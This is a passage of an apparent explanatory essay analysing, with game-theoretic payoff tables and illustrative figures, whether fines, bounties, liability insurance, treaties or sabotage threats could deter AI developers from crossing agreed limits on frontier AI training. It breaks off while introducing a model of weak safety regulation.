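# Can a deterrence regime that prices frontier AI risk be a stable Nash equilibrium?

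## What the regime is and what it means for it to be an equilibrium

A deterrence regime for frontier AI is a set of rules that penalizes crossing an agreed line in AI development heavily enough that crossing it should not be worthwhile. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The line might be an amount of computing power used in training, or an ability that no model may have. Proponents worry that the developer of a dangerous system keeps most of the profit but bears only a small part of the danger.

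Suppose a law fines anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and every developer expects the others to obey. If a developer would gain by being the only one to disobey, it has a reason to break the law, and the others have a reason to stop expecting obedience. If no developer would gain, the law can last without relying on anyone's goodwill. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a situation in which nobody gains by being the exception is called a Nash equilibrium.

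The example resembles a current political proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

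### What it means to price a risk

To price a risk is to make whoever runs it pay for doing so. The arithmetic goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an economist's essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker treated an offender like any other chooser: a person commits an offence if the utility expected from it exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write G for the gain from crossing the line compared with staying below it, d for the chance of capture and punishment, and M for the size of the penalty. An offender who escapes keeps G, and one who does not is left with G − M. On average, then, crossing brings

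(1 − d) × G + d × (G − M) = G − dM,

and it stops paying once dM exceeds G. The product dM is the price of crossing the line. If a forbidden training run would bring a developer $2 billion (an illustrative figure) and the authorities would catch and punish one offender in four, the fine must exceed $8 billion.

The product dM measures deterrence exactly only for a player who is indifferent to risk. Becker cites estimates for seven felonies in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. In his model, that means offenders like risk. Doubling the fine while halving the chance of capture leaves dM unchanged but deters such offenders less. Evidence about felonies is a poor guide to AI companies, but a regime that relies on enormous but rarely imposed fines may be weaker than its dM suggests.

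A Pigouvian tax is a different kind of price. The government charges for the harm an activity does to outsiders and lets whoever is paying decide whether to go ahead. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) include catastrophic risk among AI's costs to outsiders, and their first reason for taxing AI is that a tax makes those who cause a harm count it among their own costs. Suppose a large training run puts an expected $3 billion of harm on the rest of the world. Under a $3 billion tax, a developer who stands to gain $1 billion gives up the run, and a developer who stands to gain $5 billion pays and trains. The tax has still worked in the second case, since the run was worth more than the harm. A deterrence regime would have failed, because it aims to prevent the run. Its price has to be based on the developer's gain rather than the harm, and here it would have to exceed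 $5 billion.

Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) drew the same distinction in law between a price, which people pay for doing what the law permits, and a sanction, which they suffer for doing what it forbids. Prices suit activities such as pollution and speeding, which are sometimes worth their cost, as De Geest's *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System* (2014) notes. A deterrence regime is a sanction in Cooter's terms, but we can still speak of its price because some people treat sanctions as prices and discount the penalty by the chance of getting caught. Most people may obey a reasonable rule without making that calculation, as Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* argues, but a regime that is meant to hold when every player does what is best for itself has to deter those who do make it.

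Becker's essay covers both a tax and a ban. If catching offenders costs nothing, his best fine equals the harm done by one more offence, which is close to a Pigouvian tax. If every offence does more harm than the offender gains, his best penalty is high enough to stop all offences. Anyone who wants a hard line on frontier AI is in effect claiming that every training run above it does more harm than good. People who expect large benefits from AI will dispute that claim. If some of those runs are worth their risk, a ban would block them, while a tax would let them go ahead.

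### Four kinds of regime

Proposals for pricing frontier AI differ mainly in who detects violations and what the offender would lose. With fines and bounties, the state sets a very large fine and relies on the public to detect violations. Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the idea, proposes such fines for training a new frontier model and would give the money to whoever supplies the evidence for a conviction. The economist Robin Hanson's version, the fine-insured bounty, uses insurance to guarantee that the offender can pay.

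Liability with insurance works through the courts after the harm has happened. A developer owes damages to the people its system injures and must carry insurance so that it can pay them. Because the developer pays the premium beforehand, it faces the cost when it makes its decisions, which is important for a catastrophe that might leave no courts to award damages.

Under treaty restraint with punishment, each government promises to keep its own developers below the line, and the others punish any government that breaks its promise, using measures such as trade restrictions or, as a last resort, force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a treaty without punishment would work. They argue that if nobody can verify compliance, each side will fear the other's secret work and continue its own, and that without the threat of force states will renege.

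*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence by sabotage, which requires no treaty. Each state threatens to disable a rival's AI project if the project looks like a bid for dominance. The resulting standoff is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

No regime of this kind is in force in December 2026, though the European Union comes nearest. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2 to demand to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But it fines providers for breaching their duties, even for refusing an information request, and a provider that meets its duties may train a model of any size.

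California's frontier AI law covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it doesn't penalize them for crossing that threshold. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to publish or report required information, or that make false statements about compliance. Large developers are those with annual revenues above $500 million, so even the maximum penalty for one violation costs them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

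*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress has three serious frontier AI bills but has not passed any into law. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let a federal body set limits on how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, which is close to a line in the sense used above. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

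There is even less between governments. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that it has no enforcement or verification and is not arms control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would object that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position, but they also say that deterrence holds only if each side's readiness to disable the other's project is common knowledge. A dialogue for exchanging views falls well short of establishing that.

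### Best responses, with and without a price

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain (keep to the limit) or race (break it to get ahead). The table gives illustrative payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's first. The last two columns subtract a price dM, of 1.5 or 3, from the payoff of any developer that races.

| Choices | No penalty | Price of 1.5 | Price of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
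| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 4, −1 | 2.5, −1 | 1, −1 |
| A restrains, B races | −1, 4 | −1, 2.5 | −1, 1 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | −2, −2 |

A's best response is the choice that gives A the highest payoff, taking B's choice as fixed. With no penalty, A does better to race whether B restrains (4 against 3) or races (1 against −1), and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. Without a penalty, the only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each a payoff of 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

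This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the game to the United States and China in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They find that the two countries face this dilemma when the advantage of reaching AGI first outweighs the risk of hurrying.

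To test a regime, we start from the row in which everybody obeys and check each unilateral deviation, in which one player changes their choice while the others keep theirs. Without a price on racing, restraint fails because A gains 1 by racing while B restrains. Any price above 1 is therefore enough. At 1.5, deviating lowers A's payoff from 3 to 2.5, so A keeps restraining, and so does B. This is Becker's rule again, but here the gain that the price must exceed is the gain from racing while the others restrain.

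A also has an incentive to race if B is racing. It gains 2 by doing so, because a developer that shows restraint alone loses the contest and is still exposed to its rival's dangerous system. A price of 1.5 is smaller than this gain, so both racing remains an equilibrium, with each developer getting −0.5 rather than the −1 it would get by switching to restraint. Both are then worse off than when they raced before the law, because they now also pay the price. At a price of 3, restraint is the best response whatever the other developer does, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

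All of this assumes that the penalty is imposed, which requires an informer to come forward, an insurer to pay, a court to convict or a rival state to strike. Each of them can choose not to. The regime as a whole is an equilibrium only if enforcing it is a best response for the enforcers, just as restraint must be for the developers.

### What the test leaves open

A regime that passes the equilibrium test would persist if it were already in place and every player expected the others to comply. Passing does not establish that the players would reach it. At a price of 1.5 there are two equilibria, and if developers start out racing, none has a reason to stop alone.

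It is not enough either for everyone to agree that slower would be better. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for a slower pace of AI development, and WLRN reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Their agreement is compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player prefers mutual restraint (a payoff of 3) to mutual racing (a payoff of 1), but racing is still each one's best response. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, which is why they emphasise ways for rivals to verify each other's restraint.

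The test also doesn't show whether players would believe in the regime, and their best responses depend on payoffs as they see them. A developer that thinks the authorities catch one offender in ten, when they catch one in two, may race even though the penalty ought to have deterred it. A government that wrongly suspects its rival of racing will choose as if the rival were racing.

An equilibrium can also be bad. With no penalty, it is stable for both developers to race, though both would prefer that neither did. Restraint could also be stable and bad, if it delayed for decades a technology whose benefits outweighed its dangers. Working out who gains by deviating therefore does not answer Becker's question of how many offences a society should permit.

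## Writing the regime down as a game and listing who must be checked

Before we can check who would gain by deviating, we have to write the regime down as a game. That means stating the line that no one may cross, listing the players and what each can do, saying what each can observe and when, and writing down what every outcome is worth to each player. These steps are simple, but a careless mistake in any of them can make a regime pass the test when it should fail.

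### From the line to the payoffs

The line has to be clear enough for developers to know which side of it they are on. A limit on the computing power used in training is clear enough. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* would instead leave the definition "a little fuzzy". Today's models and the products that use them seem to be allowed, while training a more powerful base model would probably lead to a fine. A vague line is harder to evade on a technicality, but a developer that cannot tell whether it is restraining itself may face some chance of punishment either way, which weakens its reason to restrain itself. Vagueness also leaves the courts to decide where the line is, so their incentives matter more. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* acknowledges that researchers might also avoid all advanced work, including work on AI safety, for fear of breaking the rules by accident.

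The list of players should include the people who enforce the penalty. *Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) argues that a law does not by itself change anyone's payoff. An offender is worse off only if police, judges and jailers behave differently because the law exists. For many years, for example, Connecticut had a law against selling or using contraceptives, but shops sold them openly and no official intervened. Any payoff table with a fine in it therefore depends on what *Laws and Authority* calls unmodelled players, who the analyst assumes will impose it.

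The game has to list the forbidden choices as well as the permitted ones. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) rejects the claim that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement because nobody gains by departing from it. He points out that this claim counts only legal moves, whereas people play a "true game" that also contains illegal ones. Enforcers' illegal moves are easier to overlook than those of developers, which the regime exists to stop. Keeping to the regime includes detecting and punishing violations, so an enforcer who does nothing, or accepts money to do nothing, is deviating just as a developer that races is.

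What players can see, and how soon, affects which threats can influence them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed. Once the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety progress, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If that danger is great enough, holding back can be an equilibrium even without a fine. But when the firms can hide new capabilities for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

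In Abraham and colleagues' basic model, by contrast, two countries each choose once, simultaneously and with the same information. Neither can react to the other, so the model cannot include a punishment that follows a discovery. A model of a regime that relies on such punishments must specify when each party learns of a violation. Staff may know about a forbidden training run on the day it starts, an insurer may learn of it at the next audit, and a rival government may find out only when the finished model appears.

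Payoffs should record what each player actually wants, even if it ought to want something else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if firms also counted the losses to society. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets the value of winning the race safely at 1 and lets the harm from losing control of the AI exceed 1. If that harm were capped at 1, a catastrophe could count as no worse than domination by a rival.

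Some players may not count a catastrophe as a loss. Extinction Bounties' *Background Assumptions about Frontier AI Development* lists the belief that many people sincerely see a moral duty to create AI even if it ends humanity. A developer who felt this duty would weigh only the penalty, and might accept a very large one.

### A regulator that would rather not fine

Leaving one player out of the game can reverse the result. In *The Republic of Beliefs*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2018) starts with a prisoner's dilemma, adds a fine of 2 for the uncooperative choice, and then adds a third player who in effect decides whether the fine applies. The table gives Basu's illustrative payoffs, with the players relabelled as developer A, developer B and a regulator, in that order.

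| Developers' choices | Regulator does not fine | Regulator fines |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| A races, B restrains | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| A restrains, B races | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Both race | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

Suppose we leave the regulator out and assume the fine is imposed, so that only the last column matters. If B restrains, A gets 7 by restraining and 6 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 0 by racing. Restraint is A's best response either way, and the same holds for B, so the regime passes the test for a Nash equilibrium.

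The regulator is the third player. If both developers show restraint, it prefers to be ready to fine (a payoff of 1 against 0), perhaps because it gets credit for a working regime. If either developer races, it prefers not to fine (2 against 1), as a regulator might if the offender were its country's leading AI company. If all three choose at the same time, it is still an equilibrium for both developers to show restraint and the regulator to be ready to fine, but it is also an equilibrium for both to race and the regulator not to fine.

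A real regulator usually decides whether to fine after the offence, and in that case the regime fails. A can work out that once a violation has happened, the regulator will do better by not fining. If B restrains, A therefore gets 8 from racing rather than 6, which is more than the 7 it gets from restraint. The fine is not a credible threat, meaning one that would still be in the threatener's interest to carry out when the time came. Making the fine ten times larger would not help, because A does not expect to pay it. The regulator's own payoffs would have to change, for instance if sparing an offender reduced them by more than 1 through lost budget or careers. Whoever imposes that loss must then be included in the game as well.

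### Whom to include

Mailath and colleagues describe a "Game of Life" that contains everybody and every possible action, and they accept that it is far too complicated to analyse. A workable rule is to check anyone whose ordinary self-interest could make the regime fail. Suppose one player does whatever suits it best while all the others comply. If the line would then be crossed without a penalty, or the penalty would lose its force, that player has to be on the list. For example, a court has to be listed if its acquittals are final. A jailer can be left off if the prison could replace him overnight.

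Existing models of AI regulation differ in whom they include as players. *Trust or Check?* (2026) includes users and developers, and treats the strength of punishment as a given. Such a model can help show how strong punishment must be, but not whether anyone would choose to impose it. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) also includes regulators, who can choose to be strict or lenient. Being strict uses up their resources but benefits them if they catch a developer breaking the rules.

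*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers. Earlier work by the same researchers found that regulation was effective only if users based their trust in developers on how well the regulators performed. It left open how users would learn about that performance. Under the inclusion rule, users belong in a regime whose regulators depend on their approval, even though they punish nobody directly.

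Hurwicz gives several ways to keep the list from growing forever. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption. Three guards can watch one another in a circle. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting that also advanced their own careers. Hurwicz also believes that some officials are honest. They may well exist, but a regime that needs them has not passed a test based on self-interest.

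Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounty system comes close to a circle of guards, in which enforcers check one another. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson proposes bounties for proof of violations by anyone, including other enforcers, so each bounty hunter has to fear the others. The courts are not fully checked in this way, because Hanson expects judges to keep substantial discretion.

The table applies the inclusion rule to the four kinds of regime together. A fine-insured bounty depends on nearly every actor listed, while deterrence by sabotage depends mainly on the governments.

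| Player | Part in the regime | Most tempting deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Stay below the line | Cross it secretly to get ahead |
| Their staff | Refuse forbidden work and report it | Keep the job and stay silent |
| Insurers | Price the risk, monitor clients and pay their fines | Buy an informer's silence when that is cheaper than the fine |
| Bounty hunters | Find evidence and prove the offence | Sell the evidence to the offender |
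| Courts and regulators | Investigate, convict and fine | Spare a national champion |
| Host governments | Fund enforcement and let penalties stand | Exempt their own developers to win the race |
| Rival governments | Restrain their own developers and punish governments that do not | Race in secret, or leave the cost of punishing to others |
| Governments outside | Join, or refuse to host forbidden work | Attract the developers that the regime drives out |

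Under a fine-insured bounty, an insurer loses money when somebody proves an offence, so it gains from concealing offences as well as from preventing them. Its interest in prevention seems to support the regime. LawAI explains this interest with the example of fire insurance, where a company that insures a whole neighbourhood gains from precautions that no single homeowner would pay for.

In a fictional story in Extinction Bounties' *The Forward*, an insurer buys evidence that an agricultural company has cut corners. When a scientist is about to join the company, the insurer quotes her a premium equal to a quarter of her pay. Other insurers are just as wary, new staff stay away and the company goes bankrupt. Yet the insurer never publishes the evidence, and its managers are rumoured to have later sold it back to the company's founder at a large profit.

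A player can also have more than one deviation worth checking. Hanson warns in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* that a large gap between the fine and the bounty could lead hunters to create crimes for the bounties, or governments to create them for the fines. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson adds that a hunter who sees a crime coming may wait for it to happen, since prevention earns no bounty. That would be a serious defect in a frontier AI regime, because the forbidden model would already exist when the hunter collected the bounty.

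### Persons, firms or states

Most models include only one kind of player. Abraham and colleagues treat each country as a single player that guides its firms and can always speed them up by moving resources away from reducing risk. Roussel and colleagues also use two states, on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. Modeling only states suits the study of treaties, whose parties are states, and keeps the game small enough to solve.

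The drawback of this choice is that the model assumes any government that decides on restraint will achieve it. It leaves out companies that hide training runs from the government, regulators who go easy on a favourite and employees who leak. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the real contest consists of overlapping races among states, firms and researchers with different incentives, and they suggest adding private firms and more states in later work.

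Fudenberg and Koh model firms to find out when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Applying them there needs care because a government may put security or the next election ahead of anything like profit. Their model also has no employees who could reveal what a firm is hiding.

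The bounty proposals treat individual researchers as the players. An early post, *fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, imagines that Arkansas fines anyone who tries to advance AI $1,000 and pays the money to whoever turns them in. People who can't afford the fine would avoid such projects, and a larger project would be more likely to include someone willing to report everyone. For example, a member of a 200-person project who reported everyone, themselves included, would collect $200,000 and pay only $1,000. A model whose players are countries cannot include this incentive to inform on colleagues.

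An analysis that starts from the individual researcher leaves out the employer and the state. A company that wants a researcher can offer to cover the fine or the insurance premium. The penalty then has to outweigh the company's gain from the project, which may be far larger than anyone's salary. A government that wants the project to go ahead can decline to enforce the fine, or refuse to extradite its researchers to a country that would enforce it. *The Goal* itself calls the international side "secretly the hardest part".

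The inclusion rule also helps decide when to treat a company or a country as one player. It can count as one as long as nobody inside it could break the regime by following their own interest. Any person or body that could do so needs a separate row. Whether the price exceeds the gain from crossing the line should usually be tested for the firm, because it collects the profit and owes the fine. Individuals decide whether to report, and governments decide whether to join a treaty. A regime that passes at one level can still fail at another. For example, a fine that deters every company in a country does nothing to stop its government from running the forbidden project itself.

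## Checking developers: is the price higher than the gain from crossing the line?

A developer that crosses the line while its rivals obey gains g but faces an expected penalty, or price, of dM, where d is the chance of punishment and M is the penalty. By Becker's rule, restraint is its best response when dM > g. The gain g includes every effect of crossing on the developer except the penalty, so the cost of training and the developer's own share of any catastrophe are already subtracted.

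If the gain g is $20 billion and the authorities punish half of all offenders (both figures are illustrative), the fine must exceed $40 billion. It must exceed about $22 billion if they punish nine in ten, and $200 billion if they punish one in ten.

Nobody knows g with any precision. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) lists market share, easier access to capital and possibly geopolitical leverage among the rewards of being first. If the winner's prize were worth $1 trillion and crossing the line raised a firm's chance of winning by five percentage points, g would be $50 billion, and with even odds of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion. A single fine for the whole industry also has to be large enough to deter the firm with the most to gain.

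### A firm with too little to lose

A firm cannot lose more than it has. If the firm with a $20 billion gain can lose only $30 billion, a $40 billion fine and a $400 billion fine both cost it $30 billion. With a 50% chance of punishment, its expected loss is $15 billion, so it expects to come out $5 billion ahead by crossing the line. If W is the most a firm can lose and d is the chance of punishment, the price it faces is dW for any fine above W. Raising the fine further does not deter it. Only better detection can, and here the chance of punishment would have to exceed two in three.

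Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay what it owes "judgment-proof". The seriousness of this problem depends partly on what a court can seize. If the firm had $30 billion before the offence and the court could also take the $20 billion gain, the firm would stand to lose $50 billion, and a 50% chance of losing that much would deter it. But the court may be unable to take the gain, which could be a research lead or money the firm has already paid to shareholders and staff.

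Liability for actual harm makes the shortfall much larger. Friedman cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage. A firm has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond what it could ever pay, and the victims bear those losses.

Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes ordinary jail for individuals who cannot pay their fines. Hanson would make insurance compulsory and jail only the uninsured. Extinction Bounties leaves open whether to require insurance, since its fines would affect very few people.

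### Can insurance supply the missing money?

If insurance were compulsory, a developer's own $30 billion would no longer limit the price of crossing the line, because the insurer's capital would also be available to pay the fine. Suppose the fine is $50 billion and every developer must carry cover for all of it. An insurer that knows a client intends to cross the line will charge at least $25 billion, half the fine, which is more than the $20 billion gain. It will charge very little to a client it trusts not to cross.

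The scheme fails if the insurer cannot tell these two clients apart. The insurer might then charge each $2.5 billion, on the guess that one client in ten will cross. A firm that has paid this premium can cross, keep the $20 billion and leave the fine to the insurer. It is less deterred than it was without insurance, when it risked its own money. Compulsory cover therefore works only if insurers can watch their clients closely.

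Insurers may also be unwilling to sell such cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes how the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, applied a standard nine-part test of insurability to generative AI, which failed three parts outright and passed only one without difficulty. Insurers can't see how clients use AI or put a ceiling on the largest loss. Insurance also normally relies on losses occurring separately, but a defect in one widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders at once.

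Insurers offer little cover relative to the possible fines. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, less than 1% of a $40 billion fine. A lab can set up a subsidiary to insure itself, as large technology companies already do for other risks, but this adds no outside money, so the lab remains as judgment-proof as before.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money, collect a yearly payment from the developer, and lose some or all of their stake if a defined disaster happens. It assumes that five labs each pay $10 million a year and that investors want 10% to 14% of their stake annually. That would support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within some years. Even $5 billion is only an eighth of the $40 billion fine.

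Trout (2026), who works for a company that insures AI risk, makes a more hopeful case in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very little data, yet they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000. Trout also argues that crude premiums, based on factors like company size and scale of deployment, would still discourage excessive activity. But a crude premium can satisfy the developer's condition only if it rises when the developer crosses the line. An insurer that can measure computing power could raise the premium when a developer exceeds a limit on training, but probably couldn't do so for a line drawn at some dangerous ability.

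The nuclear record is decent evidence that insurers can estimate the risk of rare events when they have to, but weaker evidence that they could find the capital to cover them, because nuclear power in the United States has had a federal backstop since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. CSIS recommends preparing a similar backstop for AI. It would help compensate victims, but if taxpayers carry the largest losses for free, the developer's premium won't include those losses.

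Insuring a fine should be easier than insuring a catastrophe. The insurer knows the maximum payout in advance and must estimate the chance that a court convicts its client rather than the chance that an AI system escapes control. It would still need tens of billions of dollars per client.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman's alternative is shared residual liability. If a frontier firm causes a catastrophe and cannot pay the damages, the other frontier firms must cover the excess. Each would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power and AI revenue. Friedman models this on state guaranty funds, through which insurers cover the policies of an insurer that fails.

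Suppose the firm with $30 billion causes $130 billion of damage. Four equally risky rivals would split the remaining $100 billion, owing $25 billion each. Victims are much better off, but the offender still loses only $30 billion, so the condition for deterring it has not changed. The scheme can deter the firm only through its rivals, who now have a reason to watch it, press it to be careful and share safety tools with it. In this example, their efforts would have to raise the chance of punishment above two in three or make crossing the line less profitable.

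Making rivals share a fine, as they would share liability for a catastrophe, could backfire. They would owe money only after a conviction, so once an offence had happened they would gain by keeping it quiet. Shared liability for a future catastrophe gives them a reason to expose the offender early, because they owe nothing if the catastrophe is prevented.

Firms may also take more risks if they expect rivals to cover what they owe. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals pay nothing until the offender has exhausted its own funds. He is tempted by a lower threshold in some cases, such as when the failing firm is close to a safety breakthrough. A lower threshold would weaken deterrence unless the offender had to repay its rivals later, which Friedman suggests as an option. Without repayment, if rivals paid everything above the first $20 billion, the offender's expected loss at even odds would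 fall from $15 billion to $10 billion.

Agreements between rivals also carry a legal risk. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of paying users. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs allege the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is Amodei's September 12 call for a slower pace and the replies that the other companies' leaders posted the same day.

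If such claims can succeed, they lower the payoff from restraint. Suppose taking part in a slowdown pact costs each firm an expected $1 billion in damages and legal fees, which a firm that stays out avoids. The price of racing must then exceed $21 billion instead of $20 billion, and a fine with a 50% chance of being imposed must exceed $42 billion.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. By their reasoning, a developer does nothing wrong if it restrains itself to avoid a statutory fine, since it needs no agreement with anybody. The legal risk therefore lies mainly in private pacts, including the safety agreements that Friedman hopes shared liability would encourage. He thinks courts would probably accept genuine ones, but he would add an antitrust exemption to the law to remove doubt. Amodei's essay asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety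 conversations. A jointly owned insurer may be a legally safer way to coordinate, since Trout notes that insurers are already protected from much of federal antitrust law.

### How large a fine do the bounty proposals need?

Hanson's formula for a fine-insured bounty sets the fine at the expected harm divided by the chance of detection. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* applies this formula to human extinction. It values each life at $10 million, within the range US agencies use, and multiplies by 8.2 billion people. The expected harm from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is then $82 billion, without counting future generations. If the chance of detection is one half, the fine is $164 billion. For a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction, the expected harm is $820 trillion, even before dividing by the chance of detection. Extinction Bounties accepts that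 nobody could impose fines this large.

Like a Pigouvian tax, this fine is based on the harm rather than the developer's gain. A project with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction has an expected harm of $8.2 billion, and the resulting fine would not stop a firm that stood to gain $20 billion.

The site then argues that much smaller fines would be enough. People who can build frontier AI could have many other well-paid careers, and they reach the field through years of deliberate choices. It argues that hardly any of them would take a job that was likely to cost them $1 million within weeks. Someone might accept a single fine as the cost of months of secret work, so bounty hunters could file again for each further period, up to $1 million per person per day.

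This argument is persuasive if researchers pay the fine themselves, but less so if a rich employer pays it. A researcher who would earn an extra $300,000 from the forbidden project and faces an even chance of a single $1 million fine would expect to lose money by joining. For a firm with 200 staff on the project (again illustrative), paying one fine for each of them would cost $200 million, or 1% of a $20 billion gain.

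Daily fines are a more serious threat. If hunters could prove the offence every day, the firm would pay $200 million a day and lose its whole $20 billion gain after 100 days. But suppose there is only an even chance that they ever prove it, and that if they do, they collect for every day worked. The expected fine would then take 200 days to reach $20 billion, but the firm with $30 billion could cover only 150 days of fines. However long the project lasts, its expected loss can't exceed $15 billion, which is less than the gain. Once the firm's money ran out, the staff would owe the rest themselves, and the threat of jail might deter them even though the fine no longer deterred the firm.

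A per-person fine also falls as the team shrinks. A firm with a team of twenty would be fined $20 million a day, and even if it were convicted every day, the fines would take 1,000 days to reach $20 billion. A fine tied to the size of the training run or the firm's revenue would be harder to reduce this way.

### What the penalties now in law could deter

The laws in the European Union, California and New York do not forbid large training runs, but their fines for breaches of duty indicate the scale of existing penalties. The table shows the largest gain from a breach that each law could deter, for a firm with $50 billion in annual revenue, if the authorities imposed the maximum fine for one violation.

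| Law | Enforcement date | Maximum fine | Gain deterred if punishment is certain | Gain deterred at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1.5 billion | $750 million |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $500,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | January 1, 2027 | $1 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
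| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | January 1, 2027 | $3 million each | $3 million | $1.5 million |

The EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Article 101*, which covers providers of general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the date from which the Commission could enforce it. Prohibited uses of AI carry a higher fine of 7% (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), which would be $3.5 billion for this firm. The Commission can also restrict access to the EU market, which could cost the firm more than either fine. If a fifth of the firm's revenue came from the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it $10 billion in sales, though less in profit.

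The penalties in the two state laws are far smaller. With even odds of a penalty, deterring a $20 billion gain would take more than 40,000 violations at California's maximum. New York's penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut them to a tenth of that to bring the law closer to California's. Even the original penalties would have done little to deter a firm of this size.

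Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that a large developer also violates California's law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the framework promised not to train some kind of model, the law would in effect penalize training one. But the law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a developer that wanted to train such a model would usually find it easier to change the framework than to break the law.

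SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tied fines to the cost of computing power. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. A firm that expected to earn many times what it spent on computing would still have come out ahead after paying such fines.

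### Two models in which a price misfires

A penalty large enough to change behaviour can still change it in the wrong way. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model two companies that build a product together and share the revenue. A generalist makes a general-purpose AI model, and then a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine. Each can pay to improve the product's performance and safety. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety, with penalties strict enough that nobody sells a product below it.

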